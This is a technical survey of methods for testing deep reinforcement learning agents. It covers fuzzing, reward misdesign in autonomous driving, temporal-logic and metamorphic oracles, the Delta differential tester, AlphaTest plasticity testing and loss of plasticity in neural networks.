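Both fuzzers need informative rewards, which a well-trained agent may not produce. In CartPole, every run that reaches the time limit earns 500, whether the pole barely moved or almost fell. Prior Random Testing, the method in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ignores rewards and first tests the starting states that should be hardest.

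A tester can usually guess the hardest starting states from the task. In CartPole, they are those where the cart is far from the centre and already moving. In Lunar Lander, they are those with the strongest initial push. In Mountain Car, by contrast, the hardest start is at rest at the bottom of the valley, because the car has no momentum to help it up the hill.

The method also spreads its tests evenly, in case the guess is wrong, by choosing the point farthest from any earlier test. Suppose a starting state is one number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next, because it is 0.3 from the nearest test, and then 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest tests. This rule favours the ends of the range, which suits CartPole and Lunar Lander. For Mountain Car, the method converts each value t to 0.5 − t in the lower half of the range and 1.5 − t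 in the upper half, which moves both ends to the middle and keeps the spacing.

Real starting states have several variables, so finding the point farthest from all earlier tests becomes too slow. Prior Random Testing therefore sets one variable at a time. It chooses the variable with the widest gap, gives it a value in that gap, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values, and repeats this for the remaining variables. A confidence setting determines how much random variation it adds. None of these steps uses the results of earlier runs, so a tester could generate the whole test suite in advance.

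The team tested agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The quality-diversity row is for MAP-Elites.

| | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
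| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

The team claims to have cut testing effort by over 50 percent compared with random testing, and the table shows savings of 58 to 87 percent. On Humanoid, a walking robot with 47 variables in its starting state, the advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

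The rewards explain much of the pattern. In CartPole, all passing runs earn the same reward, and the three reward-guided methods did worse than random testing. In Mountain Car, low-reward runs surround the failures and lead MDPFuzz to them. The team's guess was also slightly off in Mountain Car, where the method gave priority to position −0.5 but the failures were concentrated around −0.3.

The team tested whether such guesses work for other agents by training three agents with different algorithms on each task except Humanoid and mapping their failures with up to 100,000 tests per agent. Within each task, the agents had blocks of failures in the areas the team expected to be hard. They also had isolated failures elsewhere, which only evenly spaced tests could find. Humanoid has too many variables to map, since testing every combination of just two values for each would require 2^47 tests,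 about 140 trillion.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison has to count every run, including those used for preparation. MDPFuzz's 96 tests on Mountain Car don't include the 2,000 passing tests that filled its pool. The agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, so 2,000 random starting states have about a 67 percent chance of including at least one failure. A tester who needed only one failure would often have found it before the fuzzing began. Computing time matters too. On Humanoid, MDPFuzz needed about 553 seconds to analyse the coverage of a single test, so the team had to switch coverage off.

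The random baseline should be checked as carefully as the new method. The Humanoid agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, fewer than the 1,261 measured over 20 repetitions. Compared with the expected 893, Prior Random Testing needs 41 percent fewer tests, rather than 58 percent fewer. For MORLOT, a simple check would have been to judge all the recorded runs with the same oracle. Most of the collisions would then have counted for both methods or for neither.

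The methods should also start with the same knowledge. Prior Random Testing is given a person's guess about where failures are likely, and the other methods aren't. The experiment had no baseline that drew random tests from those areas, so it can't show how much of the saving comes from the guess and how much from the even spacing.

Results also depend on the agent and on what the tester counts. MDPFuzz beat random testing on CartPole in Mazouni and Gotlieb's experiments, but in the later comparison it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all failures of an agent that failed fairly often, while the later study counted the tests needed to find one failure of an agent that rarely failed. Measures of variety can also disagree. Quality-diversity search aims for varied behaviour, but its starting states in the later comparison were tightly clustered,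 and it missed one group of CartPole failures completely.

Other researchers need the exact program and settings to check any of this. Mazouni and Gotlieb call for a shared framework with standard subjects and measures, and they ran their own CartPole tests with Gimitest, one candidate for that framework. The CureFuzz paper gave no settings, so the Prior Random Testing team took them from the published program and found that they did not match the paper's formulas.

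## Driving agents and the question of what counts as a failure

The fuzzers that searched CARLA for failures counted collisions, but a car that never moves has no collisions, so testers need another way to tell good driving from bad. One candidate is the training reward, which usually combines progress, speed and safety in a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published rewards for driving agents and found basic errors in most of them.

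Their review covers 19 papers, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the team wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

In one check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

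The reward published with CARLA itself is one of the seven. At each step it is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δd is the progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, Δc is the change in collision damage, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the other lane. On a 1 km route, a successful trip that ends at 60 km/h earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A trip that ends halfway in a total wreck in the other lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501. Staying parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues put damage on a scale from 0 to 1, so destroying the car costs as much reward as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

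### The crash rate that a reward accepts

A reward that ranks the parked car above the crash may still make crashes too cheap. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculate the *indifference point*, the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Then −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.25. An agent that crashes on almost three trips out of four would still score better than one that stays parked. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues count half a route for the trip that ends in the crash and add the successful trips that go with it:

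km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For a 1 km route, this gives (0.25 / 0.75 + 0.5) × 1 = 0.83 km per crash.

Isele, Rahimi and Cosgun's 2018 reward for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. An agent that crashes on about one crossing in six therefore has about the same expected return as one that never moves. Because the route is about 20 metres long, that agent crashes once every 0.11 km on average.

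The most cautious of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, has its indifference point at about 1 km per crash. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times as far between crashes. None of the nine rewards requires driving as safe as that driver's, although one came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

The comparison is unfavourable to rewards for short, difficult manoeuvres. An agent that crashed on one crossing in a hundred would average only 2 km per crash on Isele's route. But one crash in six crossings is unacceptable by any measure.

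The obvious remedy is a much larger penalty. In the example with returns of −10, −5 and 10, moving the indifference point to 1,000 km per crash would require lowering the crash return from −10 to about −15,000. But an untrained agent crashes constantly, so with such a penalty it may learn to stay parked and never practise driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

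### How the errors get into the reward

In 13 of the 19 papers, the researchers added rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can speed up learning, but the rewarded behaviour is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of them discussed such a guarantee.

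Another cause is trial and error. All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and training length that the team used.

The remaining checks look for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, and for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect the reward for progress repeatedly. Even a reward without these flaws can be wrong. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding the share of the route that the car completes. Under that reward, a taxi that always stops halfway would have the same expected score as one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

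A test that uses the training reward as its oracle can't detect any of these errors. With the CARLA reward, a tester who counted every run that returned less than 400 as a failure would pass the crash at the halfway point and fail the parked car. Running more tests would not help, because the tester would judge them all by the same formula. A search for low returns would favour parked cars over such crashes.

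### Stating requirements separately

The simplest requirement separate from the reward is a crash condition, a list of events that must not happen. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote such conditions for five practice tasks in *Learning from the Test*. In CartPole, they count both a fallen pole and a cart that leaves the track, whereas Zolfagharian and colleagues counted only a cart that leaves the track. For Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height, He and colleagues count a return below −100 as a failure, so that condition depends on the reward.

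Crashes are easy to check for, but a car can avoid them by staying still. Industry measures often include distance as well. California makes companies report how many miles their test cars drive per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a nervous safety driver makes this figure worse while preventing collisions, so it needs to be read alongside miles per collision.

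*Temporal logic* can state both what must never happen and what must happen eventually. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic: □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some moment". A requirement for the 1 km trip could be

□ ¬crash ∧ ◇[0, 360] arrived

This formula means that at every moment of the trip the car has not crashed, and at some moment in the first 360 seconds it has arrived. A program can check a recorded run against the formula. The same notation can express rules about reactions, such as requiring the car to stop within two seconds whenever a pedestrian steps into the road ahead.

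In a weighted reward, 500 metres of progress can make up for a crash. The "and" in the formula rules this out, but it also means that arriving one second late and hitting a pedestrian count equally as failures. With *signal temporal logic*, a version for measured quantities, engineers can also calculate by how much a run met or missed its requirement, and use the result to search for near misses. They still have to choose the right conditions and limits. The ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks shows that even a precisely written requirement can be wrong.

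Another way to test the reward is to ask people which of two drives was better. Most people would struggle to score a drive consistently, but they can often make this comparison. In Knox and colleagues' test, the drive people prefer should have the higher return. A single disagreement proves that the reward has a flaw, but not how serious the flaw is.

The table applies these methods to the three trips on the CARLA route.

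| Trip | CARLA return | Crash condition | Temporal formula | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | 1,003 | pass | pass | best |
| Stays parked | 0 | pass | fail | middle |
| Crashes halfway | 501 | fail | fail | worst |

Only the human ranking separates all three trips correctly, but it doesn't show whether any one trip is good enough. People may also disagree, since a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian want different things from the same car. Developers can train a reward from many such comparisons, but Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate the result without already knowing the right reward. A formula is more practical for routine testing, and human comparisons can be used to check whether it makes sense. Both methods still need a separate limit on how often a car may fail, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres.

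### Making the task easier

A crash condition or formula can show that a run failed, but not whether the agent could have done better. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) test this without knowing the right action. They make a task easier, which they call a *relaxation*, and run the agent on both versions. If it does worse on the easier one, the policy is at fault.

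Suppose a car drives along a two-lane road. At each step it moves forward one column, and it can change lanes as it does so. X marks an obstacle.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | start | | X | | | | goal |
| Right lane | | | | | | X | goal |

The agent moves to the right lane in column 2, returns to the left in column 5 and reaches the goal. The tester then removes the obstacle in column 3 and runs the agent again. This time it stays in the left lane until column 5, moves right and hits the obstacle in column 6. Its first route would also have been safe on this easier road, so the tester can tell, without working out a safe route, that the crash was avoidable.

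If the agent had crashed on both roads, the test would have shown nothing, because the crash might have been unavoidable. The test also depends on the second task being easier, but removing a parked van can let other cars go faster and make the road more dangerous. When chance affects the outcome, the tester has to compare failure rates over many runs.

Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand, and most of these made obstacles easier to avoid. They tested the method on three single-agent games and reported at the software-testing conference ISSTA (2022) that it identified avoidable failures effectively.

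*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for manual design in classical planning, where the tester has a complete logical description of the states and actions. A program can use this description to work out that one state is at least as easy as another. If the agent reaches the goal from the harder state in 12 steps, the shortest route from the easier state can't be longer than 12. An agent that takes 15 steps from there wastes at least three, even if nobody knows the shortest route. One kind of oracle creates suitable pairs by altering a state. The other stores upper limits on the shortest route for all the states that the tests encounter and compares them. On policies learned by ASNets, a type of neural network for planning, these oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for a better plan, and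 combining the two approaches nearly always worked best.

These tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which can also check single decisions. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2018 method that produces rainy and snowy versions of a road image and checks whether a driving network behaves consistently. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) expresses knowledge about a task as relations between states and actions. For driving, one such relation might be that mirroring the road should mirror the steering. An agent that steers into a wall on both roads would satisfy this relation, because it doesn't require the original steering to be correct. Gross and colleagues write that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that many relations are too trivial or too loose to reveal faults.

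Finding useful relations therefore takes expertise. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) covers robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. It uses general patterns for relations that testers can adapt to a new task. In one pattern, the output for the changed input should be a subset of the original output. Decictor, a 2025 tool by Cheng and co-workers, searches for situations where a self-driving car takes a worse path than it could. According to He and colleagues, it needs relations specific to driving and some paths already known to be optimal.

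### A challenger trained on the agent's own runs

He and colleagues avoid both requirements with a tool called Delta, which compares the agent with a second one. Software engineers call this *differential testing*: they give two programs the same input and investigate when the results differ. Training a second agent from scratch can take weeks for a large system, so Delta trains it on recordings from the safety tests:

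1. Test the agent for two hours with CureFuzz and record every state, action and reward.
2. Train a new agent, the *challenger*, on these recordings alone, without any further runs in the simulator.
3. Run both agents from the same starting state. Report an "optimality issue" if the challenger's return is higher than the agent's by more than a threshold δ, which is zero by default.
4. For another two hours, make small changes to promising starting states and repeat step 3. A state is promising if the challenger beat the agent by a wide margin, if the two agents took different paths, or if the agent's run was unfamiliar.

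The challenger can outperform the agent that supplied its training data because the recordings contain both good and bad decisions. If one run began well and another ended well, the challenger may learn to combine the two. Of the three training methods that He and colleagues tried, BCQ found the most issues. It restricts the challenger to actions similar to those in the recordings.

Delta was tested on CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. For comparison, three fuzzers designed to find crashes, including CureFuzz and MDPFuzz, were given the same BCQ challenger and the same two hours. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

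| | Agent's return | Challenger's return | Issues found by Delta | Issues found by best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per environment. It found 34 to 92 percent more than the best of the other tools, and 50.2 percent more on average. All the tools used the same challenger, so this advantage reflects how well Delta searches, not how good its oracle is. The other tools were built to find crashes rather than lost reward, and the comparison didn't include random testing. When He and colleagues stopped Delta from favouring starts where the challenger had won, its Acrobot total fell to 2,238, below MDPFuzz's 3,869.

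### What an optimality issue means

Delta assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, so one run of each agent is enough to compare them, and a higher return for the challenger proves that a better sequence of actions exists. But when δ is zero, any shortfall counts as an issue. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, the agent loses one point per step, so even reaching the goal one step later than the challenger counts.

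A large number of issues therefore doesn't mean the agent is poor. In Acrobot, Delta found the most issues of all with a challenger whose average return was slightly lower than the agent's. Two equally good agents that behave differently will each beat the other from many starting states. Similarly, in CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, challengers trained with a method called CQL had higher average returns than the BCQ challengers, but Delta found fewer issues with them. The totals also contain many near duplicates. When He and colleagues grouped the 3,752 Mountain Car issues by the path the agent took, they found only three or four patterns.

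A tester could set δ to the smallest loss that matters in practice. All the published experiments set δ to zero, so they don't show how many issues would remain at a higher threshold.

The repair results are better evidence that the issues are useful. He and colleagues retrained each agent on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it. All five agents then earned more reward on average, including a gain of 12 percent for Walker2D. A new two-hour search with CureFuzz also found fewer failures in every environment. In Acrobot they fell from 1,184 to 265, and in Hopper from 154 to 106. But the researchers didn't give any other agent the same amount of extra training on ordinary recordings, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the selected runs and how much from more training.

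For environments with randomness, He and colleagues run each agent five times from the same start and report an issue only if a statistical test finds the challenger's returns significantly higher. In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, Delta found 88 issues and the next best tool found 32. The test uses a 5 percent significance level, so it could flag up to 50 of every 1,000 starts by chance even if the agents were equally good. He and colleagues don't give the number of starts they tested, so it is unclear how many of the 88 are false alarms.

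Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann study a related approach for classical planning in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*. Like Steinmetz and colleagues, they call a state a bug only if a better plan exists from it. They define an oracle as a sufficient criterion for finding such states, so it can miss bugs, but every state it flags is a bug. Delta's oracle has the same property in a deterministic environment, as long as the reward is correct.

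He and colleagues take the reward as given and call its design a separate research problem. But the CARLA reward can rank a crash above a safe decision. Suppose the agent stays parked because the road is icy, while the challenger sets off and crashes halfway. The challenger earns 501 and the agent 0, so Delta would report the agent's decision to stay parked as an optimality issue. Retraining on the challenger's higher-reward runs would then teach the agent to crash. A tester could prevent this by discarding every challenger run that breaks a separately written safety requirement.

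## Testing whether an agent can keep learning after release

The tests described so far all run a finished policy. Some developers prefer to let the agent keep learning after release so that, for example, a warehouse robot can adapt to objects with unfamiliar shapes. Failing in a new situation may then be acceptable if the agent soon learns to handle it. The tester also has to check that the agent can still do its original job afterwards.

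*Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents AlphaTest, a tool that changes a trained agent's environment, lets the agent keep learning there for a limited time, and then measures how well it performs in both the new environment and the old one. The task stays the same. In CartPole, for example, the cart might become heavier, but the agent still has to balance the pole. AlphaTest repeats this with many changes to find out how much the environment can change before the agent can no longer adapt.

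### Definitions of adapting and forgetting

The tester first sets two pass marks, one for the new environment and one for the original. In the paper's CartPole example, an agent has adapted to a new environment if it averages at least 380 steps there, which is 20 percent below the usual 475. In the original environment, it must average at least about 450 steps, or 5 percent below the usual figure.

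Learning involves chance, so AlphaTest retrains the agent several times in each new environment, always starting from the same trained agent. It then calculates the following:

- The *adaptation probability* of an environment configuration is the share of retraining runs in which the agent reaches the first mark. Adaptation counts as successful if the share is above 0.5.
- The *regression probability* is the share of the successfully adapted agents that miss the second mark when they return to the original environment.
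- A *frontier pair* is two configurations that lie close together, where the agent adapts to one and not to the other.
- The *adaptation volume* is the share of all configurations in the tested range where adaptation succeeds.
- The *anti-regression volume* is the share of those successful configurations where the regression probability is at most 0.5.

The distance between two configurations p and q with n parameters is their average relative difference:

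dist(p, q) = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| / ((|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|) / 2)

Two configurations on opposite sides count as a frontier pair if the distance between them is at most ε, a limit the tester chooses. Biagiola and Tonella mention 0.05 as a suitable value.

### Searching for the frontier

Testing each configuration requires several training sessions, so the search can try only a few configurations. The paper's CartPole example varies the mass of the cart from 1 to 10 and the mass of the pole from 0.1 to 4. The original environment uses the lowest value of each.

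1. Double one parameter at a time until the trained agent fails without any further learning. Suppose this happens at a cart mass of 2 and a pole mass of 0.4. The first is 2 times its original value and the second 4 times.
2. Keep multiplying by these factors up to the limits. This gives cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4, or 19 combinations besides the original.
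3. Pick combinations at random and retrain the agent on each until it fails to adapt to one. This is the *exponential search*. Suppose the agent adapts to (4, 1.6) in all three runs and to (10, 4) in none.
4. Start a *binary search* between the failure and the original environment. Choose a parameter at random, set it halfway between the two configurations, and retrain the agent there. The new configuration replaces the old success or the old failure, depending on the result. Stop when the two are within ε.
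5. Return to step 3 until all 19 combinations have a result.

In the example, the binary search goes like this:

| Success so far | Failure so far | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (10, 4) | 1.77 |
| (1, 0.1) | (5.5, 4) | 1.64 |
| (5.5, 2.05) | (5.5, 4) | 0.32 |

The agent adapted to (5.5, 4) in one run out of three and to (5.5, 2.05) in two out of three. These two configurations are 0.32 apart, which is less than the example's ε of 0.5, so they form a frontier pair and the search stops. With ε at 0.05, the search would have to halve the gap in pole mass another three or four times, with three more training runs each time. One pole is almost twice as heavy as the other, but the distance is only 0.32 because it is an average that includes the equal cart masses.

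AlphaTest avoids much of the training by assuming that an agent that can adapt to one environment can also adapt to any easier one. Once the agent has adapted to (4, 1.6), the tool records (2, 0.4) as a success without any training, because both masses are lower. Likewise, it records a failure for any environment harder than one the agent failed to adapt to.

This makes mistakes more serious, and they can easily happen with only three runs. If the agent adapts to a configuration two times in three, there is a 26 percent chance that most of the three runs will fail. AlphaTest would then record a failure for that configuration and could extend it to every harder one. In the example, the two sides of the frontier differ by a single training run.

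### Turning the results into a map

To calculate the volumes, AlphaTest divides the range of each parameter into equal steps, normally 100, which gives 10,000 cells for two parameters. It puts each adaptation probability from the search into the matching cell and averages any that share a cell.

Most cells are still empty, so the tool fills them in rounds. In each round, it gives every empty cell that has at least one filled neighbour the average of its filled neighbours, until the grid is full. In the paper's example, one empty cell lies between a cell where two runs in three adapted and another where one in three did. It gets 0.5, which is just too low to count as a success. The adaptation volume is the fraction of cells above 0.5. A second grid holds the regression probabilities.

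With two parameters, the tester can view the grids as coloured maps. Biagiola and Tonella did this for CartPole, varying the pole's length and the cart's friction. None of the learning algorithms could adapt to a pole eight times the original length, but all of them could cope with the highest friction in the range. The maps also showed an isolated region where adapting caused forgetting. An agent that had adapted to poles about two and a half to three and a half times the original length, at low friction, could no longer balance the original pole, though it still could after adapting to the surrounding configurations.

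### Comparison with random search

The experiments covered CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar and Acrobot, with two to four parameters each, and used three learning algorithms. PPO learns from its recent runs, while SAC and DQN also keep a *replay memory*, a store of older experience that they go on learning from. The team did three retraining runs per configuration, each lasting up to half the original training time, and repeated every search five times.

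For comparison, a random search picked a configuration, retrained the agent on that configuration and on several neighbours at distance ε, and counted a frontier pair whenever a neighbour gave the opposite result. The table shows the average number of frontier pairs for two parameters, with AlphaTest first and random search second.

| | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5.6 / 0.8 | 6.0 / 0.6 | 5.8 / 6.6 |
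| Pendulum | 14.0 / 3.4 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 17.0 / 4.0 |
| MountainCar | 15.0 / 4.0 | 43.6 / 7.2 | 50.4 / 8.0 |
| Acrobot | 19.0 / 1.2 | 11.0 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.8 |

AlphaTest found significantly more pairs than random search in every case except DQN on CartPole, where random search found slightly more and spread them more widely. On Pendulum and MountainCar, AlphaTest's pairs were not significantly more spread out across the frontier than those from random search, even though there were more of them.

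Both methods had results for about the same number of configurations, but AlphaTest inferred most of its results. For SAC on MountainCar, it recorded results for 312 configurations but trained the agent on only about 37 of them, while random search trained on 350. Measured by computing time, AlphaTest's advantage is therefore larger than the table shows. But 37 configurations are too few to form 43.6 separate pairs. Many of the pairs must share a configuration or depend on an inferred result, and those that depend on an inferred result are only as reliable as the assumption about harder environments.

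### Adapting more and forgetting more

On MountainCar, the algorithm that adapted the most also forgot the most. The first two columns come from the paper's results table. The third is their product, which estimates how much of the whole range an agent can adapt to without forgetting the original environment.

| MountainCar | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume | Adapts and remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
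| PPO | 1.0% | 55% | 0.55% |
| DQN | 0.4% | 80% | 0.32% |
| SAC | 0.2% | 82% | 0.16% |

The paper's text describes PPO's adaptation volume as about 80 percent higher than DQN's, but by these figures it is two and a half times as large. PPO forgets the original environment after almost half of its successful adaptations. It still has the largest region where it adapts without forgetting, so a developer who needs both abilities would choose it here despite its low anti-regression volume.

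On CartPole, PPO had the highest anti-regression volume, at 95 percent, compared with 86 for SAC and 76 for DQN. It also had the highest adaptation volume. These results don't fit Biagiola and Tonella's suggestion that SAC and DQN forget less because their replay memories still contain experience from the original environment. The settings also matter, since PPO kept its earlier performance only after the team restricted how fast its policy could change.

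Doubling the retraining time for the weakest algorithm in each environment raised the adaptation volume by 35 percent on average and lowered the anti-regression volume by 10 percent. On CartPole, adaptation improved with almost no extra forgetting, but on MountainCar the adaptation volume rose by 23 percent while the anti-regression volume fell by 21 percent.

An adaptation volume is meaningful only relative to the range it was measured over. PPO's volume on CartPole was 29 percent in the comparison between algorithms, which used the narrowest range that any of them had needed, but 14 percent over PPO's own, wider range. Results also varied across the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of nearly a third of the average for PPO, so its lead over DQN's 27 percent on CartPole may be due to chance.

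AlphaTest checks the agent in separate evaluation episodes, at five points during retraining, and stops as soon as one check succeeds. Failures while the agent is still learning don't count. Ignoring them is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could break something many times before it passed. To decide whether learning can safely stay on after release, a developer would also need a limit on failures during retraining.

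### Networks that gradually stop learning

AlphaTest starts every retraining run from an agent that has just finished its original training. A system that has been learning in use for years may learn less well, because neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*, and *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Dohare and co-workers as part of the evidence for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 2021 study by Dohare and co-workers, networks trained on a long series of tasks became worse with each additional task at reducing even their training error.

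Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network can still learn new things but loses old ones as it does so. A network without plasticity may retain everything it learned but be unable to learn anything new.

Nikishin and colleagues illustrate the effect with the Atari game Up'n Down. They trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. They then trained a second network to predict how many points each saved policy would score from various positions, one policy after another. The network took longer to reduce its error with each new task, even though the tasks are closely related and practice on the early ones should have helped with the later ones. A network that started each task with new random weights did not slow down.

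The example imitates what happens in an ordinary training run. As the policy improves, the agent visits new situations, and the values it has to predict change. The agent also learns partly from its own earlier predictions, which adds to the instability. An agent can therefore lose plasticity in a single game with fixed rules, possibly before release.

### Signs inside the network

Plasticine is a software framework for studying the problem. It includes more than 13 countermeasures and records six measures during training:

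| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Dormant units | Share of units whose output is very small compared with the rest of their layer |
| Active units | Share of units with an output above zero |
| Stable rank | Number of independent patterns that make up 99 percent of a layer's output |
| Effective rank | A smoother count of the same patterns, weighted by their strength |
| Weight difference | How far the weights have moved between two points in training |
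| Gradient norm | Size of the corrections that the training data call for |

To find dormant units, the program gives each unit i in a layer of H units a score:

sᵢ = average |hᵢ| / [ (1/H) × Σ average |hₖ| ]

where h is a unit's output and the averages run over a sample of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the average outputs of four units are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The layer's average is 1, so the scores are also 2, 1, 1 and 0. With τ at 0.1, one unit in four is dormant. A ReLU that is off for every input outputs zero and also receives no corrections from training, so it can stay off permanently.

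The effective rank shows whether the remaining units do different things. If pₖ is the share of a layer's output that comes from pattern k, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97 percent of the output and the other three for 1 percent each, it is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

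None of these measures tests learning directly. Nikishin and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a weak correlation between rank and an agent's performance, and a 2023 study that found inactive units could not fully explain the loss of learning ability. Yuan and colleagues call accurate measurement an open question and recommend looking at several indicators together.

A more direct approach is to give the network something new to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, take the network's current predictions, shift each one by a random amount, and train the network towards the shifted values for a fixed number of steps. Its plasticity is the share of the error that this removes:

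P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, P is 0.8. If it falls only to 0.45, P is 0.1. An earlier version of the test, from 2023, matched its targets only to the network's average prediction, so the starting error could differ between points in training. Shifting the current predictions keeps the starting error roughly constant, which makes the results comparable.

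### Plasticity injection as a diagnosis

Even when P is low, lost plasticity may not be why an agent has stopped improving. The agent may instead never try the actions it needs to do better. To separate the two causes, Nikishin and colleagues use a method they call *plasticity injection*, which adds fresh capacity to learn without initially changing the agent's behaviour.

They freeze the last layers of the network, h_θ, and add two identical copies of a new set with random weights. One copy, θ′₁, can learn and the other, θ′₂, stays frozen. The new output is

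h_θ(x) + h_θ′₁(x) − h_θ′₂(x)

Suppose the old layers output 7 and both new copies output 3. The result is 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, as before. If training later raises the first copy's output to 5, the result becomes 7 + 5 − 3 = 9. The injection doesn't change the number of weights that can learn.

The tester copies an agent that has stopped improving, applies the injection to the copy and trains both versions further. If only the copy improves, lost plasticity is the likely cause. Nikishin and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games with a version of DQN, using three random seeds, and describe four typical cases:

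- In Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, and the injection doubled its final score. It helped even when applied after only 25 million of the 200 million frames.
- In Space Invaders, the original agent was still improving, but the injected one learned faster from about 100 million frames onwards.
- In Assault, the agent was stuck and the injection made no difference. At a score of about 2,800, the game enters a new phase that requires an action the agent hadn't needed before, so the problem was exploration.
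- In Robotank, the agent was learning normally, and the injection had no effect.

Nikishin and colleagues present lost plasticity as their best interpretation of the improvements rather than a proven cause. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the injection renews only the last two of the network's five layers and may not help an agent whose earlier layers have stopped learning.

### Restoring the ability to learn

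The simplest countermeasure is to reset part or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals and let it learn again from its replay memory. Other methods in Plasticine keep the signals between layers at a steady size, hold the weights near their starting values, or replace ReLUs with units that are never completely off.

A reset makes the agent perform badly until it relearns its task, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a machine in use. Injection avoids this sudden drop in performance. *AltNet* (2025) uses a twin network to keep performance stable while countering the loss of plasticity.

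Noise from real sensors can make it harder for an agent to keep learning after release, because the agent has to train on the noisy readings as well as act on them. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2022 study which found that noise does much more harm during training than the same noise does to a finished policy.

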